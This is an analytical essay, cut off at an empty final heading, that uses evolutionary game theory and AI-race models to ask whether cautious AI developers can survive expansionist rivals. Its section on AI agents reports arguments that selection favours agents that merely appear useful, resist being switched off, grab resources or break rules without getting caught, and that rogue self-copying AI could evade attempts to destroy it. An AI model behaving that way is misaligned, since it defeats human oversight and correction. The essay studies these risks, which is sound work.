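# Can cautious AI developers survive competition with expansionist ones?

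## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A cautious AI developer is a laboratory, a state or an AI agent that accepts slower progress or growth to reduce risk. An expansionist developer puts growth, speed or taking resources first. If a cautious developer slows down and its rivals carry on, the most powerful systems may end up with whoever took the least care. Biologists studied a version of this problem decades ago, when they asked how restraint could persist among animals that stood to gain by fighting harder. The mathematics they developed applies to any population in which some ways of behaving spread faster than others.

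AI companies now state the dilemma themselves. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, on 24 February. Under the previous version, the company had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic explained the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to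 pause dangerous AI development*.

The same reasoning applies between states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He called for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build, but he still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a hard push for a slowdown deal with China. If China were set on racing, though, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible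 "without losing to China". The two disagree about whether a deal is possible and how much time there is, but both accept that a determined rival limits how much others can slow down.

### What the competitors want, and what it means to survive

Caution at an AI laboratory can mean holding a model back for more testing or spending computing power on safety research. Laboratories compete for customers and computing power. Revenue from customers helps pay for computing power, which in turn helps attract customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's share filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. He interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI.

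A state competes for power and territory, and shows caution by holding back its own developers or accepting binding limits. A future AI agent that could act and copy itself without human help would compete for hardware to run on and for the energy and materials needed to build and power that hardware. An expansionist agent would take as much of these resources as it could, while a cautious one would leave some alone.

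For a cautious developer, "survive" can mean staying in existence, keeping its share of whatever it competes for, or staying cautious. A laboratory can remain in business for decades with a shrinking share of the market and have little say over how AI turns out. It can also hold its share by giving up the restraint that set it apart from its rivals. Staying cautious is also a matter of degree. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's revised policy, lists safeguards that the company still promises regardless of what its competitors do, including access controls and security for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

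### Payoff as growth

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members follow different strategies and earn payoffs that depend on what they do and whom they meet. In a game between people, a payoff usually measures how much somebody wants an outcome, so it is awkward to put money and injury on one scale. Maynard Smith (1974) pointed out in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that this difficulty disappears among animals, because every outcome is measured by its effect on reproductive success.

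For developers, the equivalent is growth. The payoff to caution is the rate at which the resources of cautious developers grow, or the rate at which others copy them. Nothing in the mathematics requires genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that "evolution" here often means a change in beliefs and norms over time. (Whether selection really acts on AI developers is a separate matter.) The basic rule for how shares change is short. If cautious developers hold a share p of all resources, multiply their holdings each period by W<sub>C</sub>, and the average developer multiplies its holdings by W, then their share in the next period is

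p′ = p × W<sub>C</sub> / W

A strategy gains share when it does better than the average and loses share when it does worse, even if it does well in absolute terms.

Suppose that a cautious group holds 90% of all resources and grows 20% a year, while an expansionist group holds the other 10% and grows 25%. After one year, 90 units have become 108 and 10 have become 12.5, so the cautious share has slipped from 90% to 89.6%. That hardly looks like a crisis. But the ratio between the groups, nine to one at the start, shrinks every year by a factor of 1.25/1.20, or about 1.042. The groups draw level when

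1.042<sup>t</sup> = 9, which gives t = ln 9 / ln(1.25/1.20) ≈ 54 years

After another 54 years the expansionists hold 90%.

As long as the gap in growth rates lasts, a bigger head start only delays this, unless the cautious group starts with all the resources. If it starts with 99%, it stays ahead for about 113 years, and with 99.9%, for about 169. Each tenfold increase in the initial ratio of the two groups' resources adds roughly 56 years, because the delay depends on the logarithm of that ratio.

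The outcome therefore depends mainly on how long the gap in growth rates lasts. If it closes after 20 years, the cautious group still has about 80% and keeps it. An accident, a law or a market with no room left to grow might close it. The lead can also shrink much faster than in the example. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's revenue growth of 45% in the third quarter of 2026 as not good. If a rival grew 50% a quarter while Anthropic kept growing 45%, the rival would erase a nine-to-one lead in about 16 years. No firm could keep up either rate for that long, since its revenue would multiply some thirty-billionfold, so in a fast-growing industry the gap may well close for other reasons before the rival catches up.

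The example also shows why we need to distinguish the senses of survival. When the expansionists catch up, the cautious group has grown about 18,000-fold. It is flourishing if there is always more to acquire, but if the total is fixed, the same change in shares means it has lost four-ninths of what it owned.

### Invasion and stability

So far each group's growth rate has been constant. In most conflicts it depends on which other groups are present, and this can change the outcome considerably. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) starts from the observation that animals of the same species rarely fight as destructively as they could. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash antlers but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. Maynard Smith and Price looked for a reason why holding back would benefit the individual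 animal. The accepted explanation was that unlimited fighting would harm the species, but they doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to produce this restraint.

Their central idea was the evolutionarily stable strategy: one that, once nearly everyone uses it, does better than any rare alternative. When a rare alternative does spread, it invades. To make this exact, write E(A, B) for the expected payoff to a player of strategy A who meets a player of strategy B. Let C be caution and X any alternative. Then C is evolutionarily stable if, for every X, one of these holds:

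- E(C, C) > E(X, C). Against cautious opponents, caution pays better than the alternative does.
- E(C, C) = E(X, C) and E(C, X) > E(X, X). The two do equally well against cautious opponents, but caution does better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself.

Maynard Smith derived the tie-breaking condition by writing out the average payoffs in a mixed population, where a fraction p is cautious:

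W<sub>C</sub> = p E(C, C) + (1 − p) E(C, X)

W<sub>X</sub> = p E(X, C) + (1 − p) E(X, X)

When the invaders are rare, p is close to 1 and nearly every opponent is cautious, so the left-hand terms determine the outcome. The rare meetings with invaders affect it only if those terms are equal.

In the growth example, caution is not stable, because an expansionist among cautious developers multiplies its resources by 1.25 a year while they multiply theirs by 1.20. Expansion is stable, because a cautious developer among expansionists still manages only 1.20. But a game can have more than one stable strategy, as Maynard Smith also noted, and the starting mix then determines which one takes over. A stable strategy resists invaders only while they remain below some threshold. So if caution and expansion are both stable, a cautious majority can persist at one size but be displaced at a smaller one,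 with the same incentives.

Maynard Smith and Price tested their explanation by computer, with 2,000 simulated contests for each pairing of five strategies. A win earned 60 points and a serious injury lost 100. "Hawk" always fights dangerously. "Mouse" never does, and runs from anyone who does. Among Mice, a Hawk averages 80 points and a Mouse only 29, so Hawks can invade a population of Mice. Mice can also invade a population of Hawks, where a Mouse averages +19.5 and a Hawk −19.5. "Retaliator", which fights conventionally unless attacked dangerously and then fights back dangerously, resisted invasion. A Hawk among Retaliators averages −18.1, while Retaliators average 29 against one another.

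A Mouse among Retaliators also earns 29, since neither ever attacks first, and the two remain tied when they meet Mice. Strictly speaking, Retaliator therefore fails the tie-breaking inequality, and Mice can accumulate by chance. While nobody attacks, this loss of defences can go unnoticed. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator stable anyway, because no strategy does better. But they calculated that if Mice exceed 7% of the population, a strategy that makes occasional unprovoked attacks, and presses on when it meets no resistance, replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

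The success of restraint also depended on how likely injury was and how much an animal lost by retreating. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that striking first would become the stable policy if the chance of serious injury from a single dangerous move rose from 10% to 90%. Hawk also won if retreating unhurt was as bad as being seriously injured, as it would be for an animal with only one fight in its life to win. The race to advanced AI would be a contest of this kind if it happened only once and second place were worthless.

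### Two earlier versions of the argument

A well-known source for the pessimistic view, that people who show restraint are gradually outnumbered by those who don't, is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968). Garrett Hardin, a biologist, described a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. His main subject was population growth, and one of the proposals he attacked was appealing to people's consciences. If some people respond by having fewer children and others ignore the appeal, the next generation will contain proportionally more descendants of those who ignored it, and the difference will widen with each generation. Hardin argued that conscience is therefore "self-eliminating". He thought this would happen whether children got the attitude from their parents' genes or from their upbringing.

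This is the 20% and 25% example with families in place of developers, and it depends on the same assumption that the gap lasts. It also depends on parents passing their attitudes on to their children. If people pick up restraint from friends, teachers or laws, those with few children can still win converts, and the cautious share may hold steady or rise. The definition of payoff above therefore includes copying as well as growth.

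Andrew Bard Schmookler, in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), applied selection to whole societies. He imagined a group of tribes within reach of one another and with no authority above them. They may all live in peace if they all choose it. But if one tribe wants conquest, each of its neighbours will be destroyed, be absorbed by the conqueror, withdraw to somewhere remote and undesirable, or defend itself, which requires becoming more like its attacker. All four outcomes spread the aggressor's ways. A single tribe can therefore force the struggle for power on all the others, who cannot secure peace just by choosing it themselves.

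Sorting the fates by the sense in which a tribe survives shows how bleak the parable is, though Schmookler did not sort them this way himself. The AI laboratory equivalents in the last column are loose analogies.

| Fate | Still exists? | Keeps its share? | Still peaceful? | For a cautious laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | No | No | No | Bankruptcy |
| Absorption | Its people do, under new rule | No | No | Takeover by a rival |
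| Withdrawal | Yes | No | Yes | Retreat to a niche |
| Imitation | Yes | Possibly | No | Dropping its safeguards |

None of these fates preserves all three. Still, Schmookler denied that his theory was rigidly deterministic, and he conceded that a long trend towards more powerful societies does not prove that selection for power caused it. He also thought that weaker societies could live beside stronger ones for generations or even centuries before meeting one of these fates. He hoped humanity would use that time to end the anarchy between societies, because he believed that only government can restrain power for the sake of other values.

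Schmookler and the biologists differ on defence. A tribe of Retaliators, peaceful towards the peaceful and dangerous when attacked, would seem to escape all four fates. Schmookler would probably count it as an imitator, because matching an aggressor's power means reshaping a society's technology, organisation and even its ideology. Maynard Smith and Price's simulation leaves this out by giving every contestant the same fighting ability, so a Retaliator sacrifices nothing to stay armed. A laboratory that slows its research is in a worse position than a snake that wrestles instead of biting, because the snake keeps its fangs while the laboratory gives up some of the capability it would need to answer a rival.

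## Whether selection acts on laboratories, states and AI agents

The growth rule and the contests between Hawks and Mice describe populations under natural selection. AI developers may not form such a population, and laboratories, states and AI agents fall short of it in different ways. The usual test comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who argued in 1970 that selection acts wherever three conditions hold:

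- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: later members resemble the earlier ones they came from.
- Differences in reproduction or survival: some variants leave more successors than others, or last longer.

The growth rule contains all three. If expansionists multiply their holdings by W<sub>X</sub> each period, the cautious share changes by

p′ − p = p(1 − p) × (W<sub>C</sub> − W<sub>X</sub>) / W

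The term p(1 − p) measures variation, and it is zero when everyone is the same. The bracket after it is the difference in growth. Inheritance enters as an assumption, namely that whatever a cautious developer adds to its holdings stays cautious. Suppose instead that a fraction u of cautious holdings turns expansionist each period and none turns back. Then

p′ = (1 − u) × p × W<sub>C</sub> / W

A small failure of inheritance can reduce caution's share more than a sizeable difference in growth does. In the earlier example, where caution starts with a 90% share and grows 20% a year while its rivals grow 25%, slower growth lowers its share by about 0.4 percentage points in the first year. If 1% of cautious holdings also become expansionist, the share falls by another 0.9 points.

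Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, so a population can meet them even when selection is weak. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use Peter Godfrey-Smith's scale, which runs from clear cases of selection to marginal ones. In a clear case, there are many small variations, copying is accurate but not perfect, and success depends on an individual's own characteristics. Empires are marginal because they grow and shrink without reproducing. Most computer viruses are also marginal, since they reproduce but do not mutate. Laboratories and states resemble empires, while AI agents that copied themselves would be more like computer viruses.

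### Laboratories

Only a handful of laboratories work at the frontier of AI. They differ in how cautious they are, but selection has few firms to act on. When one of five firms fails, the cause may as easily be a lawsuit or bad luck as its attitude to risk. Inheritance is also weak. A laboratory's policies persist through its founders, staff and written rules, but its managers can rewrite the rules at any time.

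This is why models of imitation suit laboratories better than models of birth and death. In a model of birth and death, caution declines because cautious developers grow slowly or go under. In a model of imitation, the developers all stay and their strategies spread from one to another. From time to time a developer compares its payoff with a rival's and decides whether to copy the rival. One common version sets the probability of copying at

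1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(rival's payoff − own payoff)</sup>)

where β measures how strongly the difference in payoffs affects the decision. With β at zero, the developer might as well toss a coin. With a large β it nearly always copies a rival that is doing better and ignores one that is doing worse.

The two kinds of model can give very different timescales. Slower growth took 54 years to reduce the cautious share from 90% to half. If a single laboratory held that 90%, one board decision could reduce it to zero, and another could restore it. Firms also act on forecasts, whereas a snake cannot switch from wrestling to biting in anticipation of other snakes doing so. For example, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise while saying that the situation it feared had not yet come about.

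Firms copy techniques as well as policies. Boudry and Friederich point out that companies constantly borrow from rivals, especially when some publish their models, and that this weakens selection because an advantage doesn't stay with the company that found it. This is partly good for a cautious laboratory, which can narrow the gap in growth by adopting a rival's faster training method without its attitude to risk.

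### States

Kenneth Waltz applied the idea of selection to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He compared states, which have no government above them, to firms in a market. In his account, states that fail to copy the successful practices of others fall behind or disappear, so states come to resemble one another whatever their leaders want. This is close to Schmookler's parable, with imitation as the usual outcome.

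How strongly elimination selects among states depends on how often states die and which ones do. Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's *State Death*. But in *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival fears that the other will seize the territory in between and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. A state's location predicted its death better than its weakness did, and other states can't copy a location as they could a policy.

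Fazal also found that conquest and occupation almost stopped eliminating states after 1945. She credits a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. In a later essay, *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she called Russia's invasion of Ukraine the most threatening test of that norm since the Second World War.

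Douglas Lemke's *How States Die* complicates this explanation. It widens the definition of a state to include groups that controlled territory without international recognition. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo reports that the norm of sovereignty after 1945 seems to have lowered death rates more among these groups than among sovereign states. One would expect the norm to protect recognised states best. The review still finds Lemke's results more consistent with a rule-based society of states than with realism, Waltz's school.

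Waltz noted that few states die compared with firms, so his argument has to rest largely on imitation. A cautious state today is in more danger of losing its share of power than of disappearing. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, agrees that choice and imitation explain more of the modern world than selection does, but he doubts that this will last. Technology now changes so quickly that whatever gives a state an advantage may be obsolete before it spreads. If technology stopped changing, advantages would last long enough for selection to act on them.

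### AI agents

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the most direct argument that selection acts on AI agents. He argues that companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI outperform those that keep people in charge, so competition pushes all of them to hand over more and check less. He also argues that the agents themselves meet Lewontin's conditions, because they differ in goals and abilities, new ones build on old ones, and people copy some far more than others.

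Hendrycks then argues that being useful helps an agent spread, but so does merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, or gaining control of resources. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes do better. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. In nature, altruism can persist when animals help their relatives or exchange favours, but AI agents are not related to humans and will gain little from human favours once they are far more capable. He concludes that even if some developers build altruistic agents, less altruistic ones from other developers will displace them.

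Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions may hold for AI, but point out that the same conditions hold for dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and have made most breeds meek by not breeding from animals that attack people. On this view, selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces, while domestication can produce whatever traits the breeder wants. AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill.

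Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that the breeders are under pressure themselves and will select whatever keeps them competitive. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation, where safety improved greatly under fierce competition because passengers and regulators demanded it. Security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt the airline Pan Am. Aviation is a favourable example, though, because a crash harms the airline's own customers, and others can switch to a rival. Choosing a safer AI supplier would not protect a customer from a disaster that harmed everyone alike.

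The comparison with dogs also leaves out the developers. If the fastest-growing developers care mostly about speed, human control over how agents reproduce will give them fast, risky agents that obey them. Domestication is a good answer to the fear that competition will produce disobedient machines, but it does little to help a cautious laboratory compete with developers who select their agents for speed.

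Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) restates the argument in response to the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They also distinguish breeding from selection without human control, but think AI research is edging towards the latter. When anyone can download and alter a model, many people do the selecting, and some will favour models that evade filters. Boudry replies that thousands of separate farmers bred medieval crops, and that breeders with different aims make it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type. Different aims offer little reassurance, though, if most breeders share one that matters, such as speed.

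Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that people bred farm animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect who is in control, whereas they breed AI for intelligence. Boudry points to chess programs, which play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than they used to be. But a chess program can only choose moves, so escaping its owner's control would never have helped it win.

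Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually "go feral", copying itself without human supervision, through accident or malice. He agrees with his critics that imperfect attempts to destroy it would favour the copies best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and thinks a rogue system would threaten human existence only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

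### What accurate copying does

The comparison with antibiotics assumes that the copies differ. Living things vary partly because cells make mistakes when they copy DNA. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate for complex cells of at most one mutation per ten billion base pairs copied. At that rate, at most about a quarter of the copies of a genome with three billion base pairs, roughly the size of the human one, would contain a mutation. Software can be copied far more accurately. A computer can calculate a short code from the original file and another from the copy, and discard the copy if the codes differ.

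Accurate copying and rapid growth can therefore go together. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, noted that a digital mind's copies would be identical to the original and would need no time to mature, so a population might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single agent would become about a billion in 30 days. Yet if every copy is exact, p(1 − p) stays at zero for any inherited trait, and selection among them has nothing to act on. A defence that exploits a flaw in one copy may well work against them all. (Copies can still pick up different memories as they work, but selection can build on those differences only if later copies inherit them.)

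Perfect copying does not protect a cautious agent from an expansionist one of another design. If two lines of agents copy themselves perfectly but grow at different rates, the faster line still gains share. Perfect copying only stops each line from adapting further by accident, so new variation has to come from people who retrain the agents or from agents that redesign themselves. Boudry and Friederich expect intelligent agents to plan such changes, so selection would still not be blind. But an expansionist agent that can plan could redesign itself to expand faster without waiting for a chance mutation.

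Accurate copying helps a cautious agent stay cautious. Assadi suggests that error correction might allow advanced AI to preserve complicated values indefinitely, and that people might be able to reset a system whose goals have drifted. In the growth rule, this keeps u close to zero.

### Whether coordination can switch selection off

Bostrom feared that competition might gradually remove everything people value. In one of his scenarios, digital minds hand more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, because this is efficient, until nothing conscious is left. In another, they remain conscious but only work, since those who make time for art or friendship fall behind. He counted as losers both those who die out and those who survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

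Bostrom argued that if evolution does tend in this direction, the only remedy is to change which traits help their owners multiply. He thought this would take a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which need not be a world government. In the example with growth rates of 20% and 25%, an annual levy of 4% on expansionists' holdings would remove their advantage, since 1.25 × 0.96 = 1.20. The levy would have to reach every expansionist group, because any that escaped it would keep growing at 25% and eventually overtake the rest.

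Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, and their larger numbers helped them win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

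A world government could prevent such an outcome by banning advantageous practices that people do not want. Assadi thinks strong coordination between independent parties might also prevent it. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along by one spot each day and enforced the system themselves. If an agreement bound its parties tightly enough that they acted as a single power, it might count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so Assadi and Bostrom nearly agree on this point.

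In Assadi's remaining possibility, defence is much easier than attack, so a community can ignore its competitors without any agreement. The Andaman Islanders may have remained hunter-gatherers for so long because farmers could not reach them by sea, but farmers meanwhile took most of the world's good land. A strong defence would likewise protect only what a cautious group already holds. It would not secure empty territory, where the economist Robin Hanson expects selection to favour the fastest settlers.

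Assadi turns these possibilities into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are absent. Assadi offers no estimates of his own. If each safeguard had an even chance of being present, the bound would be one in eight. For the bound to fall below 1%, each safeguard would need an equal chance of more than 78%. The calculation assumes that competition is certain to prevail when all the safeguards are missing, which is doubtful for firms and states that can choose whom to imitate.

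It also covers a very long period. Assadi remarks that even a world government lasting a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life. A cautious developer may need far less time. If it started with 90% of all resources, needed five years to make its systems safe, and grew 20% a year while its rivals grew 25%, its share would fall only to 88%.

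## When a safe strategy can resist a faster, unsafe one

Expansionists in the growth example suffered no losses from their extra speed. A real developer that skips safety work may suffer losses later, when its product fails or somebody exposes what it did. These losses could protect cautious developers if they are large enough and fall on the developer that took the risk. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of an AI race that we can use to calculate how large they need to be.

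### The race and its payoffs

Two developers compete to dominate some field of AI, and in each round they choose between safe and unsafe work. Six quantities describe the race:

- W is the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish.
- B is the prize for finishing first. Developers who tie split it equally.
- b is the benefit available in each round, such as revenue from early products. The developers divide it in proportion to their speed.
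- c is what safety work costs a safe developer in each round.
- s is the speed advantage. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at speed s, so the unsafe one finishes in W/s rounds.
- p is the private risk, the probability that a developer who is always unsafe loses everything it has gained.

(In the growth rule, p stood for the cautious share and W for a growth factor. Here they stand for risk and rounds.)

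Han and colleagues usually set b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Two safe developers earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each per round, and two unsafe developers earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it takes 2.4 of the 4 units, which leaves the safe one with 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. So, ignoring the risk of an accident, a developer earns more in every round by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same four payoffs in a race played by language models, and people played a version of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

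Developers race in pairs drawn from a population of 100. A developer's payoff is its average earnings per round. Developers copy one another according to the imitation rule described earlier, and very occasionally one tries a different strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume that these trials are so rare that each newly tried strategy either takes over or dies out before the next trial. They then calculate what fraction of the time the whole population follows each strategy.

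A developer can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

### How much private risk it takes

With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, and the benefit of 4 hardly matters. We can therefore drop b and c and measure payoffs in units of B/W. Two safe developers tie, so each earns 1/2. A safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one, because it always finishes second. The unsafe one wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, which makes s per round, and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is

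k = (1 − p)s

Two unsafe developers tie and earn k/2 each.

| Payoff to | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | k | k/2 |

From these four numbers we get three thresholds for private risk.

- Safety is collectively better when everyone earns more by being safe than by being unsafe. This requires 1/2 > k/2, or **p > 1 − 1/s**.
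- Safety is evolutionarily stable when a lone unsafe developer among safe ones earns less than they do. This requires 1/2 > k, or **p > 1 − 1/(2s)**.
- Safety is risk-dominant when it pays better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires 1/2 + 0 > k + k/2, or **p > 1 − 1/(3s)**.

For s = 1.5, the thresholds are about 0.33, 0.67 and 0.78. Putting b and c back into the 100-round race changes each threshold by less than half a percentage point. Han and colleagues give the thresholds for collective benefit and risk dominance but not the one for stability, which can be derived from the same payoffs.

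Risk dominance matters because the population is finite. A stable strategy drives out newcomers on average, but with 100 developers a few newcomers can spread by luck. To take over, they have to pass through every mix from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100, and averaged over the whole journey the mix is even. If Z is the number of developers and β measures how strongly they respond to payoffs, then in a large population

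(chance that one safe newcomer takes over an unsafe population) / (chance that one unsafe newcomer takes over a safe population) ≈ e<sup>β(Z/2)(1/2 − 3k/2)</sup>

with β scaled to payoffs in units of B/W. The ratio exceeds one exactly when safety is risk-dominant. A stronger response to payoffs makes the difference between the two chances larger but never changes which is greater.

The table below applies the thresholds to four levels of risk, again with s = 1.5.

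| Private risk p | Payoff if all are safe | Lone unsafe developer among safe ones | Payoff if all are unsafe | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Unsafe work spreads and developers earn more |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Unsafe work spreads and developers earn less |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | A safe majority can hold, but unsafe work wins in the long run |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Safety wins in the long run |

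At a risk of 0.6, each developer gains by cutting corners while everyone else is safe, but if they all do so, each ends up with 0.30 instead of 0.50. Han and colleagues call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Consistent with these thresholds, unsafe developers took over in their simulations at a risk of 0.6, while safe and conditionally safe ones did at 0.9. In a follow-up, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) test whether pledges could work in place of regulation.

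Even at a risk of 0.9, though, safe development struggles to spread when it is rare. A lone safe developer among unsafe ones earns nothing, while they earn k/2, so unsafe development is also stable at any risk below 1. Safe development can take hold only by chance or if enough developers are safe from the start.

Han and colleagues call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, and they think enforcing safety there would do harm. This conclusion depends on how they measure payoffs. Because they count earnings per round, a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time counts for 50% more. If only the size of the prize mattered, two unsafe developers would earn (1 − p)/2 each, which is never more than 1/2, and the innovation zone would disappear. They also measure social welfare as the average payoff to developers. This leaves out any harm to the public, so it can't show that unsafe development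 is good for society.

The thresholds also show that speeding up safety work has limited benefit. Even when an unsafe developer is only 1% faster, safety is stable only if the private risk is above 0.505. A tiny lead wins the unsafe developer the whole prize instead of half, so it takes a risk of about one half to cancel the gain.

Reciprocity doesn't help in a short race either. A conditional developer is safe at first and cuts corners only after its rival does, much like Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliator, which resisted Hawks by fighting back. But the developer falls behind during the round before it responds, and after that it can only match its rival's speed. It loses the prize as surely as a developer that is always safe, so the same thresholds apply to it.

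Having more competitors makes things worse. With N developers in each race, Han and colleagues find that safety is risk-dominant only when

p > 1 − 1/(N H<sub>N</sub> s), where H<sub>N</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

For five developers and s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.94, while the threshold for collective benefit stays at 0.33. A safe developer among safe rivals now expects only a fifth of the prize, but one that switches to the unsafe strategy still wins all of it, so safety is stable only above 1 − 1/(Ns), or about 0.87.

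### When the race is long

In a very long race, the prize is so distant that the benefits of each round matter more. If W is a million and B is still 10,000, the prize is worth 0.01 per round, compared with a benefit of 4. We can therefore ignore B and use the round payoffs of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, with the unsafe ones multiplied by 1 − p.

| Private risk above which safety is | Short race | Long race |
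|---|---|---|
| Collectively better | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Evolutionarily stable | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Risk-dominant | 0.78 | 0.64 |

A faster rival now takes only 60% of each round's benefit, so a safe developer no longer loses everything by being slower. As a result, the range in which safety would be better for all developers but loses in the long run shrinks from 0.44 to 0.14.

Exposure also matters in a long race. The full model includes a probability that an unsafe developer is caught in any given round and loses that round's benefit. In a short race, this loss is trivial compared with the prize. In a long race with a 50% chance of exposure each round, a lone safe developer among unsafe ones earns 1.8, because it collects the whole benefit whenever its rival is caught. The unsafe developers earn at most 1.5 against one another, so the safe strategy can spread from a single developer even if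 private risk is zero.

The dilemma can also reverse. With that chance of exposure and a private risk below 0.33, developers would earn more if they all acted unsafely, but they end up acting safely. Han and colleagues conclude that long races may call for policies that encourage risk-taking. This conclusion again counts only the developers' earnings.

The paper's case for conditional safety in long races is weaker than it looks. The paper finds that, without any exposure, the conditional strategy is risk-dominant once private risk exceeds 0.25. But that threshold depends on payoffs that apply the accident risk only to the unsafe rival, even though the conditional developer acts unsafely just as often after their first round. If both faced the same risk, the threshold would be 0.50.

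Competition between AI companies has features of both the long and the short race. The companies earn large revenues along the way, as in a long race. But if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic expects to lose unless it can get AI to improve AI, the company sees itself in a short one.

### When the disaster strikes everyone

All these thresholds assume that an accident hurts the developer that caused it. Suppose instead that unsafe work creates a risk D of a disaster that wipes out everyone's gains, and that there are no private accidents. In a population that is nearly all safe, the expected payoffs are

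safe: (1 − D)/2

unsafe: (1 − D)s

The unsafe developer earns 2s times as much as the safe one, or three times as much when s = 1.5, whether D is 1% or 99%. In the growth rule, the factor 1 − D multiplies both the cautious group's growth and the average, so it cancels and the shares change as they would without any danger. Under imitation, raising D shrinks the gap between the payoffs but never reverses it, so developers still copy the unsafe strategy, but more slowly.

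Unsafe development therefore always invades, even when D exceeds 1 − 1/s (0.33 in the example) and everyone would be better off if all developers were safe. A shared risk of 0.9 does not protect safe development, although a private risk of that size was enough for it to win.

Han and colleagues examined a form of shared risk and reported that their results for short races still hold. In their model, an unsafe developer's accident also reduces the payoff of its safe rival in the same race. That rival has already lost the prize and has almost no payoff left to lose, so the thresholds stay the same. The calculation doesn't cover a disaster that also ruins safe developers who were racing only each other.

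A safe strategy is therefore better able to resist an unsafe one when more of the damage falls on whoever caused it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by two of the model's creators, argues that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first and most directly on its developers and immediate users. This is plausible for an AI system that leaks customers' data or sabotages its owner's computers. Competitors could then gain from the culprit's losses, as in the case of Pan Am. But if the harm soon spreads from the developer to everyone, the fact that it hit the developer first doesn't affect who wins.

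### Developers that think ahead

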